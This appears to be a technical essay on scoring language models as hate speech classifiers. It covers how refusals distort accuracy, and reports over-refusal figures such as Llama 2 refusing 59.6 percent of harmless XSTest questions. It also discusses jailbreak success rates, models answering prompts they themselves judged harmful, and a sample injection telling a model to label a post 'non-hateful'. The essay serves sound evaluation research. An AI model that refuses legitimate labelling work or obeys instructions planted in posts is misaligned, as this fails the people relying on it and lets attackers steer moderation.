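The yes/no score assumes that the first token is the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. In misalignment, the most likely first token isn't a label, as when a reply begins "I believe". In misinterpretation, the first token looks like a label but isn't one. For example, the reply "No one should be mocked for their accent, so yes, this is hateful" would be counted as a "no".

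Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch in six models from 2023. They compared the option whose letter had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written answer. On survey questions, the two differed in up to 66 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and as few as 13 percent for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, but a considerable part was unrelated to safety. Examples in the prompt could also skew the first-token choice. When the prompt contained a sample answer of "C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was "C" about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

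Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when researchers altered the prompt, according to *Look at the Text* (2024). Where the two answers agreed, they were about equally stable.

In newer models, the likeliest first token seems to match the written answer more often. Among the instruction-tuned models that Zahraei and colleagues tested, the two matched in 92.5 percent of 595,865 replies. That figure excludes refusals, which caused much of the earlier mismatch. It also comes from survey questions with numbered answers, not from hate speech labels.

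Cappelletti and colleagues improved the match by starting the model's reply with a fixed phrase that led into the answer. Across eight models and 14 sets of questions, this raised average first-token accuracy by 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) to 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). For Gemma, though, a clearer instruction in the prompt achieved most of the gain on many of the sets. With sensitive posts, starting the reply can also make a model answer when it would otherwise have refused, so a rise in label mass may reflect the opening phrase rather than a greater willingness to label the post.

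Cook and Song tested a compromise that keeps the written answer. The model replies in free text. The developer then asks it whether that answer is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "True" as a measure of confidence. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as scoring the labels directly, with an AUROC of 0.741 compared with about 0.76.

### Models that reason before answering

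Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first output token are useless, and a one-token limit would cut off the answer. The developer has to let the reasoning finish and take the score from the probabilities at the first token of the answer.

That score depends on a single line of reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the post is hateful", the model will almost certainly answer "yes", even if it could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. Running the model several times and counting the labels captures some of this uncertainty, but it takes more compute and is crude. When Cook and Song sampled ten answers from models that did not reason first, the share of matching answers had an AUROC of only 0.569.

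Restricted output works best here if the restriction begins after the reasoning. The developer can have a second model extract the answer, or use software that turns on the restriction when the model outputs a chosen marker. *The Format Tax* reports that models recover most of the accuracy they lose to structured formats if they reason freely first. Reasoning first does not prevent hidden refusals, however. If the model decides to decline at the end of its reasoning, restricted output will still produce a label, and only the reasoning or a low total probability on the allowed labels at the start of the answer will reveal the refusal.

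Starting the reply with a fixed phrase is also awkward with these models, because the phrase would come before the reasoning. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* instead added a rule to the system prompt requiring the final answer to begin with the phrase. The API for models such as GPT-5.4-mini does not return token probabilities, so a developer can't calculate a score or a label mass and has to rely on the written answers.

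## How to count refusals in the score

A post the model refused to classify has no label to compare with the correct one. The tester can drop the post or count it as hateful, non-hateful or an error. This choice can change a model's accuracy by more than ten points and can change which of two models scores higher.

### Four rules applied to the same replies

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 posts, 300 of them hateful. The model refuses to classify 90 hateful and 60 non-hateful posts. It labels 180 of the remaining 210 hateful posts and 64 of the remaining 640 non-hateful posts as hateful. It therefore labels 850 posts in total, 756 of them correctly (180 hateful and 576 non-hateful).

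| Rule for refused posts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 756 / 850 = 88.9% | 180 / 244 = 73.8% | 180 / 210 = 85.7% |
| Count as hateful | 846 / 1,000 = 84.6% | 270 / 394 = 68.5% | 270 / 300 = 90.0% |
| Count as non-hateful | 816 / 1,000 = 81.6% | 180 / 244 = 73.8% | 180 / 300 = 60.0% |
| Count as errors | 756 / 1,000 = 75.6% | 180 / 304 = 59.2% | 180 / 300 = 60.0% |

Counting refusals as hateful gives the highest recall, although the model identified no more hate than under the other rules. The error rule treats every refused post as mislabeled, so a refused hateful post becomes a false negative and a refused harmless post becomes a false positive. Because the model never called the 60 refused harmless posts hateful, a tester could leave them out of the precision figure, which would then stay at 73.8 percent.

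The right rule depends on what happens to refused posts. Counting refusals as non-hateful fits a platform that leaves up everything its model doesn't flag, while counting them as hateful fits one that hides refused posts. If a platform sends refused posts to human reviewers, the useful figures are the accuracy on answered posts and the number of posts the reviewers have to read, which is 150 here. Counting every refusal as an error doesn't describe any real system, but it gives the worst-case score.

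Two of the rules can also reward a useless model that refuses every post. If refusals counted as hateful, this model would score 68.8 percent on HateCheck, because that share of its posts is hateful. If refusals counted as non-hateful, the model would score 95 percent on a feed where 5 percent of posts are hateful.

### Bounds on accuracy

None of these figures is necessarily the accuracy the model would have had if it had labelled every post. That depends on how it would have labelled the refused ones:

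*overall accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × u*

Here *c* is the share of posts the model answered, *a* is its accuracy on those posts, and *u* is its unknown accuracy on the rest. In the example, *c* × *a* is 0.85 × 0.889, or 0.756. If the model would have labelled every refused post wrongly, *u* is 0 and the overall accuracy is 75.6 percent. If it would have labelled them all correctly, *u* is 1 and the overall accuracy is 0.756 + 0.15, or 90.6 percent. The difference between these two bounds always equals the refusal rate.

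If we drop refused posts and treat the score as accuracy on the whole set, we assume that the model would be as accurate on the refused posts as on those it answered (*u* = *a*). Here, it would have had to label about 133 of the 150 refused posts correctly. If it labeled only half of them correctly, its overall accuracy would be 83.1 percent, not 88.9.

The same reasoning gives a range of 60.0 to 90.0 percent for recall and 59.2 to 80.8 percent for precision. A second model that answered everything with 83 percent accuracy could be better or worse than this one at labelling the full set, but one with 92 percent accuracy would be better however this one would have labelled the posts it refused. These ranges don't include the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of posts.

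### Coverage

A classifier's coverage is the share of posts it answers, which is 85 percent in the example. For a chat model, coverage equals the valid-label rate if hedges and unreadable replies also count as unanswered.

The term comes from research on selective classifiers, which may abstain instead of giving a label. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes such a system as two functions, one that predicts a label and another, *g*, that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of *g*. The error rate on answered posts, called the selective risk when every error counts equally, is

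*selective risk = average of (error × g) / coverage*

In the example, the model made 94 errors in 850 answers, so its selective risk is 11.1 percent. Abstaining more often can lower this figure, so it means little without the coverage.

A developer usually controls this trade-off. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes choosing a target coverage and setting the abstention threshold to match it. Safety tuning offers no such threshold, and a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsure. For example, the model may refuse to label an obvious threat but guess at an obscure joke.

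Suppose one model refuses 15 percent of posts and another answers all of them. A tester can set aside the 15 percent of answers in which the second model is least confident, then compare the two error rates at equal coverage. This removes the advantage the first model gets from answering fewer posts, although the two models will still be scored on different posts.

For many models, the scoring rule makes little difference. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports the share of unusable answers from 18 models on a task about explicit hate speech. The share was zero to three decimal places for 15 of them, including GPT-4o mini, 0.1 percent for the smallest Gemma 3, and 9.2 and 10.2 percent for two small Llama 3.2 models. These figures include every reply the researchers couldn't match to a label, so the Llama failures may not have been refusals.

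### Refusals are not random

Dropping unlabeled posts does not systematically bias the score if the missing labels are a random sample, a condition statisticians call "missing completely at random." *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) found roughly this condition in survey answers generated by a Llama model, where the missing items followed no pattern.

Refusals of sensitive material follow patterns. In the rewriting test by Im and colleagues, models tended to refuse the more toxic posts. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes a similar problem in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. Models asked to identify themes refused an average of 44 percent of requests, mostly because they classed the descriptions of violence as too graphic. As a result, the analysis left out much of what the survivors said on the study's main questions.

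Refusals can also depend on who a text is about. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting out a room. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. When asked how it would feel about the situation, it refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what action to take, it refused 58 requests about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Dropping the refusals before measuring bias would have removed this difference in treatment from the data.

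Putting the refusals back and scoring their wording didn't reveal the difference either. Kashif and colleagues tried seven automatic measures of bias. The measures that could distinguish biased from unbiased text mostly scored polite refusals as harmless, so the nationality the model refused more often appeared to be treated with less bias. One list of hateful words flagged every refusal, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list.

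Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias score. The equivalent for hate speech detection is a refusal rate for each targeted group, with separate rates for hateful and non-hateful posts. A model with an overall refusal rate of 15 percent could classify nearly every post about women but refuse half of the posts about Muslims.

In the worked example, the model refused 30 percent of the hateful posts but only 8.6 percent of the others. This imbalance barely affects accuracy by itself. If the model had classified the refused posts of each kind as accurately as the answered ones, its overall accuracy would have been 88.7 percent, compared with 88.9 percent when refusals are dropped. Dropping refusals inflates the score much more if the refused posts are harder to classify than other posts of the same kind.

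Dropping refusals can still be reasonable. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* dropped refusals to edit posts because they were useless as examples of edited text. Its remaining results therefore apply only to posts that the models edited.

### How the rule changes a ranking

Sun and colleagues left refused posts out of their scores because most of their models refused few or none. On the yes/no task, this gave GPT-5 an accuracy of 74.3 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5 answered only 919 of the 1,178 posts and labelled 683 correctly, while GPT-5-mini answered all of them and labelled 796 correctly.

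GPT-5's published accuracy, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) fit only one split of its 259 refusals, 147 hateful posts and 112 non-hateful ones. Its accuracy under all four rules follows from that split:

| Rule for refused posts | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 74.3% | 67.6% |
| Count as hateful | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Count as non-hateful | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Count as errors | 58.0% | 67.6% |

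GPT-5-mini gave more correct labels, but GPT-5 could have been anywhere from 58.0 to 80.0 percent accurate on the full set, so these results can't show which model would have labelled it better.

Leaving refusals out of the score also hid part of the benefit of ARCADE, the staged debate that made GPT-5 refuse less often. In the published scores, which exclude refusals, the debate raised GPT-5's accuracy by 13.7 points, from 74.3 to 88.1 percent. When refusals count as errors, accuracy rose by 24 points, from 58.0 to 82.0 percent, because the debate produced correct labels for many posts that GPT-5 had previously refused to classify.

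### Counting guardrail messages as hate

Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, used the opposite rule. In September and October 2023, they asked Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 whether each HateCheck text was hateful, and told the models to answer only yes or no. Some texts triggered what they call the models' guardrails, and the model responded with a message about hateful or offensive language. They counted every such message as a "hateful" label.

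Newer models have replaced Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Falcon, but the scoring problem remains. Llama 2 correctly identified 100 percent of the hateful cases, to the nearest percent, but only 46 percent of the non-hateful ones. GPT-3.5 identified 98 percent of the hateful cases and 73 percent of the non-hateful ones. Falcon identified 43 and 56 percent, which is worse than guessing.

Counting guardrail messages as hateful could produce the nearly perfect recall and many false flags seen in Llama 2. Kumarage and colleagues suspected that this had happened with some counterspeech. A post that quotes an insult to condemn it might set off the guardrails, and the scoring rule would then count it as hateful.

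They favour another explanation for Llama 2's false flags in general, which is that the model relied on swear words and group names. The paper doesn't count guardrail messages, so its results can't show how many of the roughly 630 false flags came from the model's judgement and how many from the scoring rule. Dönmez and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 model refused few posts, which is some evidence that refusals were not the main cause, though they used different posts and prompts.

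Not every guardrail message is a refusal. "This text contains hateful language" answers the question, but in the wrong format. "This text contains offensive language" doesn't settle whether the post is hateful, because harmless posts can contain swear words, as some in HateCheck do. Kumarage and colleagues advise testing the code that turns replies into labels, especially on counterspeech. Saving the original replies would let other researchers apply a different rule.

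### The GPT-4o mini meme study

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* tested a model released in July 2024 on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, where changing either the picture or the words can turn a hateful meme into a harmless one. The researchers excluded three invalid items and ten replies that their code couldn't read. The model refused 144 of the remaining 487 memes.

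To find out what triggered these refusals, the researchers resent each refused meme's image without the separate text and asked the model to analyse its content. They attributed the original refusal to the image if the model refused again, and to the text if it answered. Images and text each accounted for 72 refusals, which the researchers took as evidence of separate filters for the two.

The probe can't support that conclusion. Memes in this collection have their words printed on the picture, so sending only the image did not remove the text. The researchers never sent the text alone, and the combination of text and image could also have caused refusals. The first prompt also told the model to identify hateful memes, while the second asked only for a description. Some refusals may have disappeared because of the new wording or by chance.

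The scores have a more basic problem. The paper says that they cover the 343 answered memes, and the caption of its confusion matrix (the table of correct and incorrect labels) says that it excludes refusals. But the matrix adds up to 487:

| | Labelled hateful | Labelled non-hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 113 | 12 |
| Non-hateful memes | 104 | 258 |

The published accuracy of 76.2 percent, precision of 52.1 percent and recall of 90.4 percent all match this matrix, so they include the refusals. The researchers explain in an appendix that they counted every refusal as hateful so that the results would include all 487 memes.

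If they applied that rule throughout, 144 of the 217 "hateful" labels were refusals, and GPT-4o mini itself called only 73 memes hateful. The paper doesn't say how many of the refused memes were hateful, but the matrix limits the number to between 40 and 113. The model's performance on the memes it answered depends almost entirely on where in that range the number falls:

| | If 40 refused memes were hateful | If 113 were hateful |
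|---|---|---|
| Correct "hateful" answers | 73 | 0 |
| Wrong "hateful" answers | 0 | 73 |
| Precision on answered memes | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered memes | 96.5% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy with refusals as errors | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Both extremes are unlikely, but the published figures don't rule them out. The paper concludes from the low precision that the model flags memes aggressively, but at least 31 of the 104 false positives must have been refusals, and all 104 could have been. The paper also presents false positives and refusals as separate problems, which counts some memes twice.

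Even the AUROC of 0.807, which measures how well the model's confidence separated hateful from harmless memes, is partly an artefact. The researchers gave each refusal a confidence of 0.9, so nearly 30 percent of the scores used to calculate it did not come from the model. The study shows that GPT-4o mini refused many memes under this prompt, but not how accurately it labelled the rest.

### Is a refusal evidence of hate?

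The researchers justified their rule by assuming that the model refuses content that violates its policy against hate speech. There is some sense in this, because a model that refuses hateful posts more often than harmless ones does reveal something about a post by refusing it. How much it reveals depends on the mix of posts:

*share of refused posts that are hateful = h × p / (h × p + n × (1 − p))*

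Here *p* is the share of all posts that are hateful, and *h* and *n* are the refusal rates for hateful and non-hateful posts. In the worked example, *p* is 0.30, *h* is 0.30 and *n* is 0.086, so 60 percent of the refused posts are hateful, twice the share in the full set. A refusal in this example is evidence that a post is hateful, though weaker evidence than a "yes", which is right 73.8 percent of the time. Because most of the refused posts are hateful, counting refusals as hateful gives higher accuracy than counting them as non-hateful.

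On a feed where 5 percent of posts are hateful, the model with the same refusal rates would refuse 150 hateful posts and about 814 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so only 16 percent of the refused posts would be hateful. At these rates, most refused posts are hateful only if hateful posts make up more than about 22 percent of the feed.

The argument also depends on the model reacting to hate rather than to sensitive material in general. GPT-5's results on posts with images are evidence against this, because it refused hateful posts only slightly more often than non-hateful ones with hateful text or images. In the meme study, between 28 and 78 percent of the refused memes were hateful, compared with 26 percent of all memes. The researchers had the correct labels, so they could have checked their assumption by counting.

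Kashif and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused more requests about North Koreans than otherwise identical requests about another nationality. If a hate speech classifier behaved the same way, counting its refusals as hateful would also lead a platform to remove more harmless posts about some groups than about others. A refusal is a better reason to send a post to a human reviewer than to remove it. Labelling a sample of refused posts by hand would show how many are hateful on a particular platform.

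## Detecting hate speech and resisting jailbreaks are different abilities

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreak tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, but a request to label a post is not harmful. A developer looking for a hate speech classifier therefore can't assume that the model that resists jailbreaks best is also good at recognising hate.

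### Three kinds of test

| | Jailbreak test | False-refusal test | Detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Harmful requests, often disguised | Harmless requests that look harmful | Posts with known labels |
| What counts as success | Declining | Answering | Giving the correct label |
| Main score | Attack success rate | False refusal rate | Accuracy |
| What a high score means | The model often complies with harmful requests | The model often refuses legitimate requests | The model separates hateful from harmless posts well |
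| Example | HarmBench | XSTest, OR-Bench | HateCheck |

Like accuracy, the other two scores are simple proportions:

*attack success rate = harmful requests the model complied with / harmful requests sent*

*false refusal rate = harmless requests the model refused / harmless requests sent*

A low attack success rate means high jailbreak robustness, but measuring it requires deciding what counts as compliance. A model may apologise and then provide the harmful content anyway, so *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a GPT model instead of a phrase search to judge the replies.

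The rate also depends on which jailbreaks the researchers try. Becker and colleagues used the same two jailbreak prompts to repeat an earlier study of machine-written hate speech. GPT-4's total fell from 312 hateful texts to none, and GPT-3.5's fell from 1,079 to 455. A low rate may only mean that a model's developer has dealt with those particular prompts.

In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured false refusals with 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). They also wrote 200 harmful counterparts, such as how to kill a person, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions. They sorted the replies by hand into full refusals, partial refusals and full compliance.

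OR-Bench also consists of harmless prompts that models may wrongly refuse. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform that combines more than 40 safety and security tests, uses 1,319 OR-Bench prompts in ten categories.

The first XSTest results, though dated, show why a tester needs both the harmless and the harmful questions. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully or partly refused every harmful question, but also 59.6 percent of the harmless ones. Mistral 7B without a safety prompt refused only 1.6 percent of the harmless questions, but fully complied with 64 percent of the harmful ones.

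Some of XSTest's harmless questions, such as why gay people can't travel through time, pair a real group with an absurd form of discrimination. Llama 2 fully or partly refused 40 percent of these. Even these refusals are only indirect evidence about labelling hate speech, because the model had to answer a question about a group rather than judge somebody else's post.

### Two invented models

Suppose a developer gives two models 200 harmful requests, 250 harmless requests that look harmful, and 1,000 posts, of which 300 are hateful. Both models label every post.

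| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0 / 200 = 0% | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| False refusal rate | 100 / 250 = 40% | 5 / 250 = 2% |
| Hateful posts caught | 294 / 300 = 98% | 285 / 300 = 95% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 350 / 700 = 50% | 35 / 700 = 5% |
| Accuracy | 644 / 1,000 = 64.4% | 950 / 1,000 = 95.0% |

Model A resists every harmful request and detects slightly more hate speech than Model B, but it also flags half of the harmless posts. Model B is a much better classifier, although it would be dangerous as a public chatbot because it complies with nearly every harmful request. That compliance matters less if the developer writes every prompt and the software accepts only a label as output.

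A third model could do well on both tests, resisting jailbreaks and labeling hate speech accurately, but its developer would have to run both to find out.

### When a refusal is a success

The reply "I can't help with that" passes a jailbreak test if the prompt asked for a racist leaflet, but fails a false-refusal test if the prompt asked how to kill a Python process. If the prompt asked whether a post is hateful, the reply gives no label, and its effect on the model's score depends on how the tester counts refused posts. Deniz and colleagues handle this by setting separate rules for each kind of test. For example, a model that admits it doesn't know passes their tests for made-up facts but fails their false-refusal tests.

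In the XSTest study, GPT-4 fully refused 97.5 percent of the harmful questions, which was the desired response. But when Röttger and colleagues then asked it to classify other models' replies, it refused to classify 11 from Mistral 7B, which included instructions for murder and genocide, so the researchers had to label those themselves.

Refusals had a much larger effect on the now obsolete Gemini Pro in *SALAD-Bench* (2024), a safety benchmark that includes multiple-choice questions. The model was right in 78.71 percent of its valid answers but only 44.19 percent of all questions, which implies that it gave a valid answer to about 56 percent of them. The paper attributes the refusals to overly strict safety restrictions.

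Researchers sometimes reuse a jailbreak test as a detection test by sending its prompts to a classifier and counting how many it flags. The *BELLS-O* paper (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which benchmarks systems that detect harmful prompts and replies, argues that the results are unreliable. Attackers often refine jailbreak prompts against one model, so a classifier's score partly reflects that model's weaknesses. A test with only harmful prompts also can't show how often the classifier flags harmless ones.

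Hate speech fits jailbreak tests poorly for another reason. Waibl and colleagues left it out of their jailbreak set because most of their examples were statements rather than requests. "Disabled people are faking it" doesn't ask the model to do anything, so the model has nothing to refuse.

### Evidence from models tested on both

No published study appears to report a correlation between hate speech detection and jailbreak robustness across a group of models. The largest related analysis, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, none of which measures hate speech detection.

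They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark from its pattern of successes and failures, then compared the 134 models with complete scores. Ability on HarmBench had a correlation of 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench; both test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

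This trade-off did not appear in every test of harmful requests. AdvBench, for example, grouped with a health benchmark instead, perhaps partly because both tests identify refusals by matching phrases. The analysis is good evidence that a high refusal score can come from general strictness, but it can't show whether strict models label posts worse.

GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b wrote no hate speech when Becker and colleagues asked them for statements about identity groups. In a separate study, Waibl and colleagues asked the same two models whether prompts were harmful. GPT-5-nano flagged 69.8 percent of the 100 hate speech examples, and gpt-oss-20b flagged 66.3 percent of those for which it gave a verdict. Ministral 3B, which is much smaller than most of the models tested, flagged 91 percent.

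Two models are far too few to establish a correlation, and the wording of the question may have lowered their detection rates. The models were asked whether "the following prompt" was harmful, with no mention of hate speech. A model could have recognised a statement as hateful but judged that replying to it would do no harm. Still, the results show that a model can write no hate speech in testing and yet miss about a third of hateful statements when asked a general question about harm.

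### Recognising harm and resisting it

The two abilities could plausibly be linked. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must have some way to tell them apart, and the same knowledge could help it label posts. *SafetyBench* (2023) reported that models' scores on multiple-choice questions about safety correlated with how safely they answered ordinary requests.

Hate speech detection and jailbreak robustness could be correlated because more capable models do better at both. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposes checking how closely each safety benchmark correlates with general capability across models. If detection and robustness each had a correlation of 0.7 with capability, and nothing else connected them, their correlation with each other would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A researcher would have to account for capability before concluding that one ability supports the other.

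A model can recognise a request as harmful and still fail to resist it. Ding and colleagues gave seven models 500 disguised harmful requests, once to answer and once to judge for harm. Qwen2.5-72B recognised all of them as harmful but resisted only 21 percent. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) also reports a gap of about 80 percentage points between recognition and resistance for this model, and nearly 60 for Llama-3.1-70B.

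For two smaller models, Ding and colleagues report how often recognition and response disagreed across four types of jailbreak. Combining those figures with the attack success rates gives the full breakdown, assuming that both cover the same requests:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the harm and resisted | 51% | 13% |
| Recognised the harm but complied | 21% | 62% |
| Missed the harm but resisted | 15% | 6% |
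| Missed the harm and complied | 13% | 19% |

Llama was somewhat more likely to resist requests it recognised as harmful, resisting 71 percent of them and 54 percent of those it didn't recognise. Qwen was no more likely to resist the requests it recognised, resisting 17 percent of them and 24 percent of the rest.

Larger commercial models have shown the same mismatch. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Mistral Large had flagged every harmful prompt in the harassment and discrimination category, so a general inability to detect harm does not explain why it answered.

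One possible cause is that models process a prompt differently when judging it than when answering it. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* reports that models paid more attention to a prompt's harmful words when judging it.

Training can use a model's ability to recognise harm to improve its resistance to jailbreaks. Ding and colleagues used each model's own judgements to reward safe replies, and the attack success rate fell from 34 to 0 percent for Llama and from 81 to 0 percent for Qwen. Ordinary safety tuning had not made full use of the models' ability to recognise harm.

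Work on models' internals also suggests that the abilities are partly separate. Earlier research had found distinct internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked instead at a model's weights (its parameters). They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would disrupt harmful replies, then removed the weights that mattered most for harmful replies but little for ordinary tasks, about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the total.

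The three main models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters, then produced far less harmful content, even when jailbroken. They could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as writing malware, also reduced the models' ability to write hate speech. A model could therefore lose much of its ability to produce hate speech without losing its ability to recognise harm.

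As a side effect, the altered models sometimes refused even prompts that only asked them to detect or explain harm. They could still do both tasks when the researchers wrote the start of the reply for them.

All these experiments concern harmful requests rather than hateful posts, so even a strong link between recognising such requests and resisting them might not extend to labelling counterspeech.

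### Altered posts and posts that address the model

A classifier may label ordinary posts accurately but fail when people change their posts to avoid detection. This third property, robustness to altered posts, differs from both detection ability and jailbreak robustness. One way to measure it is

*evasion rate = hateful posts no longer flagged after alteration / hateful posts flagged before alteration*

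Becker and colleagues also call this an attack success rate. The term can therefore refer to how often a model complied with harmful requests or how often a classifier missed hateful posts, so a developer comparing published figures has to check which one each figure measures.

They tested three purpose-built classifiers on machine-written hate speech after using software to alter its spelling, words or whole sentences. Even the least effective type of alteration got 71.1 percent of 120 texts past OpenAI's current moderation classifier, and 66.7 percent of a second sample. The current classifier was still slightly harder to evade than its predecessor.

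These rates apply to a persistent attacker, because the software usually tried more than 100 versions of each text. The researchers did not test chat models this way, so the rates don't apply directly to them. HateCheck includes simpler misspellings, which are closer to what a classifier processes every day.

An altered post may also stop being hateful, in which case the classifier is right not to flag it. When Becker and colleagues read ten paraphrased texts that one classifier had not flagged, four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group. A person therefore needs to confirm that each altered post still deserves its original label.

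Models can also flag harmless text because it is presented in an unusual way. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 flagged 0.3 percent of plainly worded harmless prompts but 7.8 percent of harmless prompts presented in the style of a jailbreak. For Ministral 3B, which had caught more of the hate speech examples than any other system, the rate rose from 1.7 to 40.7 percent. These prompts were requests rather than social media posts, but the results show that a low false positive rate on ordinary text may not hold when the form changes.

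A post can also contain text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to label the post "non-hateful". Security researchers call this prompt injection. A model with perfect jailbreak robustness could still follow such an instruction, because the label is not harmful output and safety tuning does little to prevent it.

The closest evidence comes from Waibl and colleagues, who tested chat models on two collections of prompt injections. No model flagged more than 69.2 percent of the attacks. The researchers asked whether each prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection, and did not measure whether the added text changed a label.

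Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a verdict on only 1,336 of the 2,228 prompts in these collections, most of which were harmless. It may have refused the other 892 or replied to the text inside the prompt instead of the question about it, and either would leave a moderator without a label.

A developer can test a chat model more directly by pairing each post with an altered copy that has the same correct label:

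*loss of accuracy = accuracy on the original posts − accuracy on the altered copies*

Separate figures for misspelled posts and posts that address the model would show which kind of change causes the loss. The developer should also count refusals separately in each group, because a change may make the model refuse without affecting the label it would have given.

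## Safety-tuned, uncensored and purpose-built models compared

If safety tuning causes refusals and wrong labels, a developer might prefer a model with less of it. Many "uncensored" models are available to download. People usually make them by training an open chat model on replies that contain no refusals, or by editing its weights so that it stops refusing. Another option is a model built only to classify text.

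### Safety-tuned against uncensored models

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared how well models with minimal safety tuning and models with much more of it classify explicit and implicit hate speech. On a measure the paper calls strict accuracy, the safety-tuned models scored 69.0 percent and the uncensored models 64.1 percent. Both kinds of model failed on irony, their accuracy varied with the group under attack, and they were so overconfident that their stated certainty was not useful.

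The gap used to be much larger. In Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint, the safety-tuned group scored 78.7 percent and the uncensored group scored the same 64.1 percent as now, so the lead has shrunk from 14.6 points to 4.9. The cause is more likely a different set of safety-tuned models, or a different way of scoring their replies, than a change in the test posts, which would probably have moved both scores. Whatever the cause, the size of the lead depends heavily on how the comparison is set up.

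A five-point lead is also small compared with the effect of how refusals are scored. On the H-VLI posts, GPT-5's accuracy was 16 points higher when refusals were excluded than when they counted as errors. Uncensored models should rarely refuse, so counting refusals as errors would mainly penalise safety-tuned models, and excluding them would mainly inflate those models' scores. Such a comparison needs a valid-label rate next to each accuracy figure.

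Selvaganapathy and Nasim also told the models to answer as someone with particular political views. These personas changed the uncensored models' answers more than the safety-tuned models' answers. Resistance to personas is mostly an advantage for a platform, because a stray political hint in the prompt will change the labels less. It could be a drawback if the safety-tuned models are also less responsive to the platform's own definition of hate speech.

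Personas can change which errors a model makes without changing how many. The University of Queensland (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 personas with fairly extreme political positions altered the precision and recall of hate speech detection rather than its overall accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 posts are hateful. One persona catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 15 harmless posts, while another catches 35 and wrongly flags 5. Both are 80 percent accurate, but the first has a recall of 90 percent and the second 70 percent.

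The preprint of *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* describes safety alignment as "a strong ideological anchor" that makes models resist personas. The published version says only that higher accuracy and resistance to personas occur together, and it attributes the difference to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to safety alignment in isolation.

The newer wording is easier to defend because deployed models differ in many ways at once. A company's safety-tuned model may be larger, newer or better at following instructions than an uncensored one, and the retraining that removes refusals can damage other abilities. To isolate the effect of safety tuning, a researcher would need two versions of one model that differ only in that tuning. Suppressing the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, would come close, though it could also disturb other behaviour.

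The result is decent evidence that switching to an uncensored model won't improve the labels, but only weak evidence that safety tuning itself improves them.

### Using safety tuning as the detector

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's reluctance as a classifier. Optimus is a system for training chatbots on conversations from untrusted sources, such as web forums, without making them toxic. Its first stage must identify the toxic conversations.

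One way to detect toxic exchanges without labelled examples is to show a short exchange to Llama 2 Chat, a heavily safety-tuned model from 2023, and ask whether it is safe to write the next turn, yes or no. The software calculates a yes/no score from the token probabilities, and the exchange counts as toxic if "no" gets at least 0.5. The researchers averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt.

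They tested it on 12,000 toxic exchanges, which included insults, threats and hate speech, and 12,000 harmless ones:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 98% | 86% | 91% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 92% | 73% | 80% | 7.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 87% | 68% | 74% | 13.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 99% | 55% | 71% | 0.5% |
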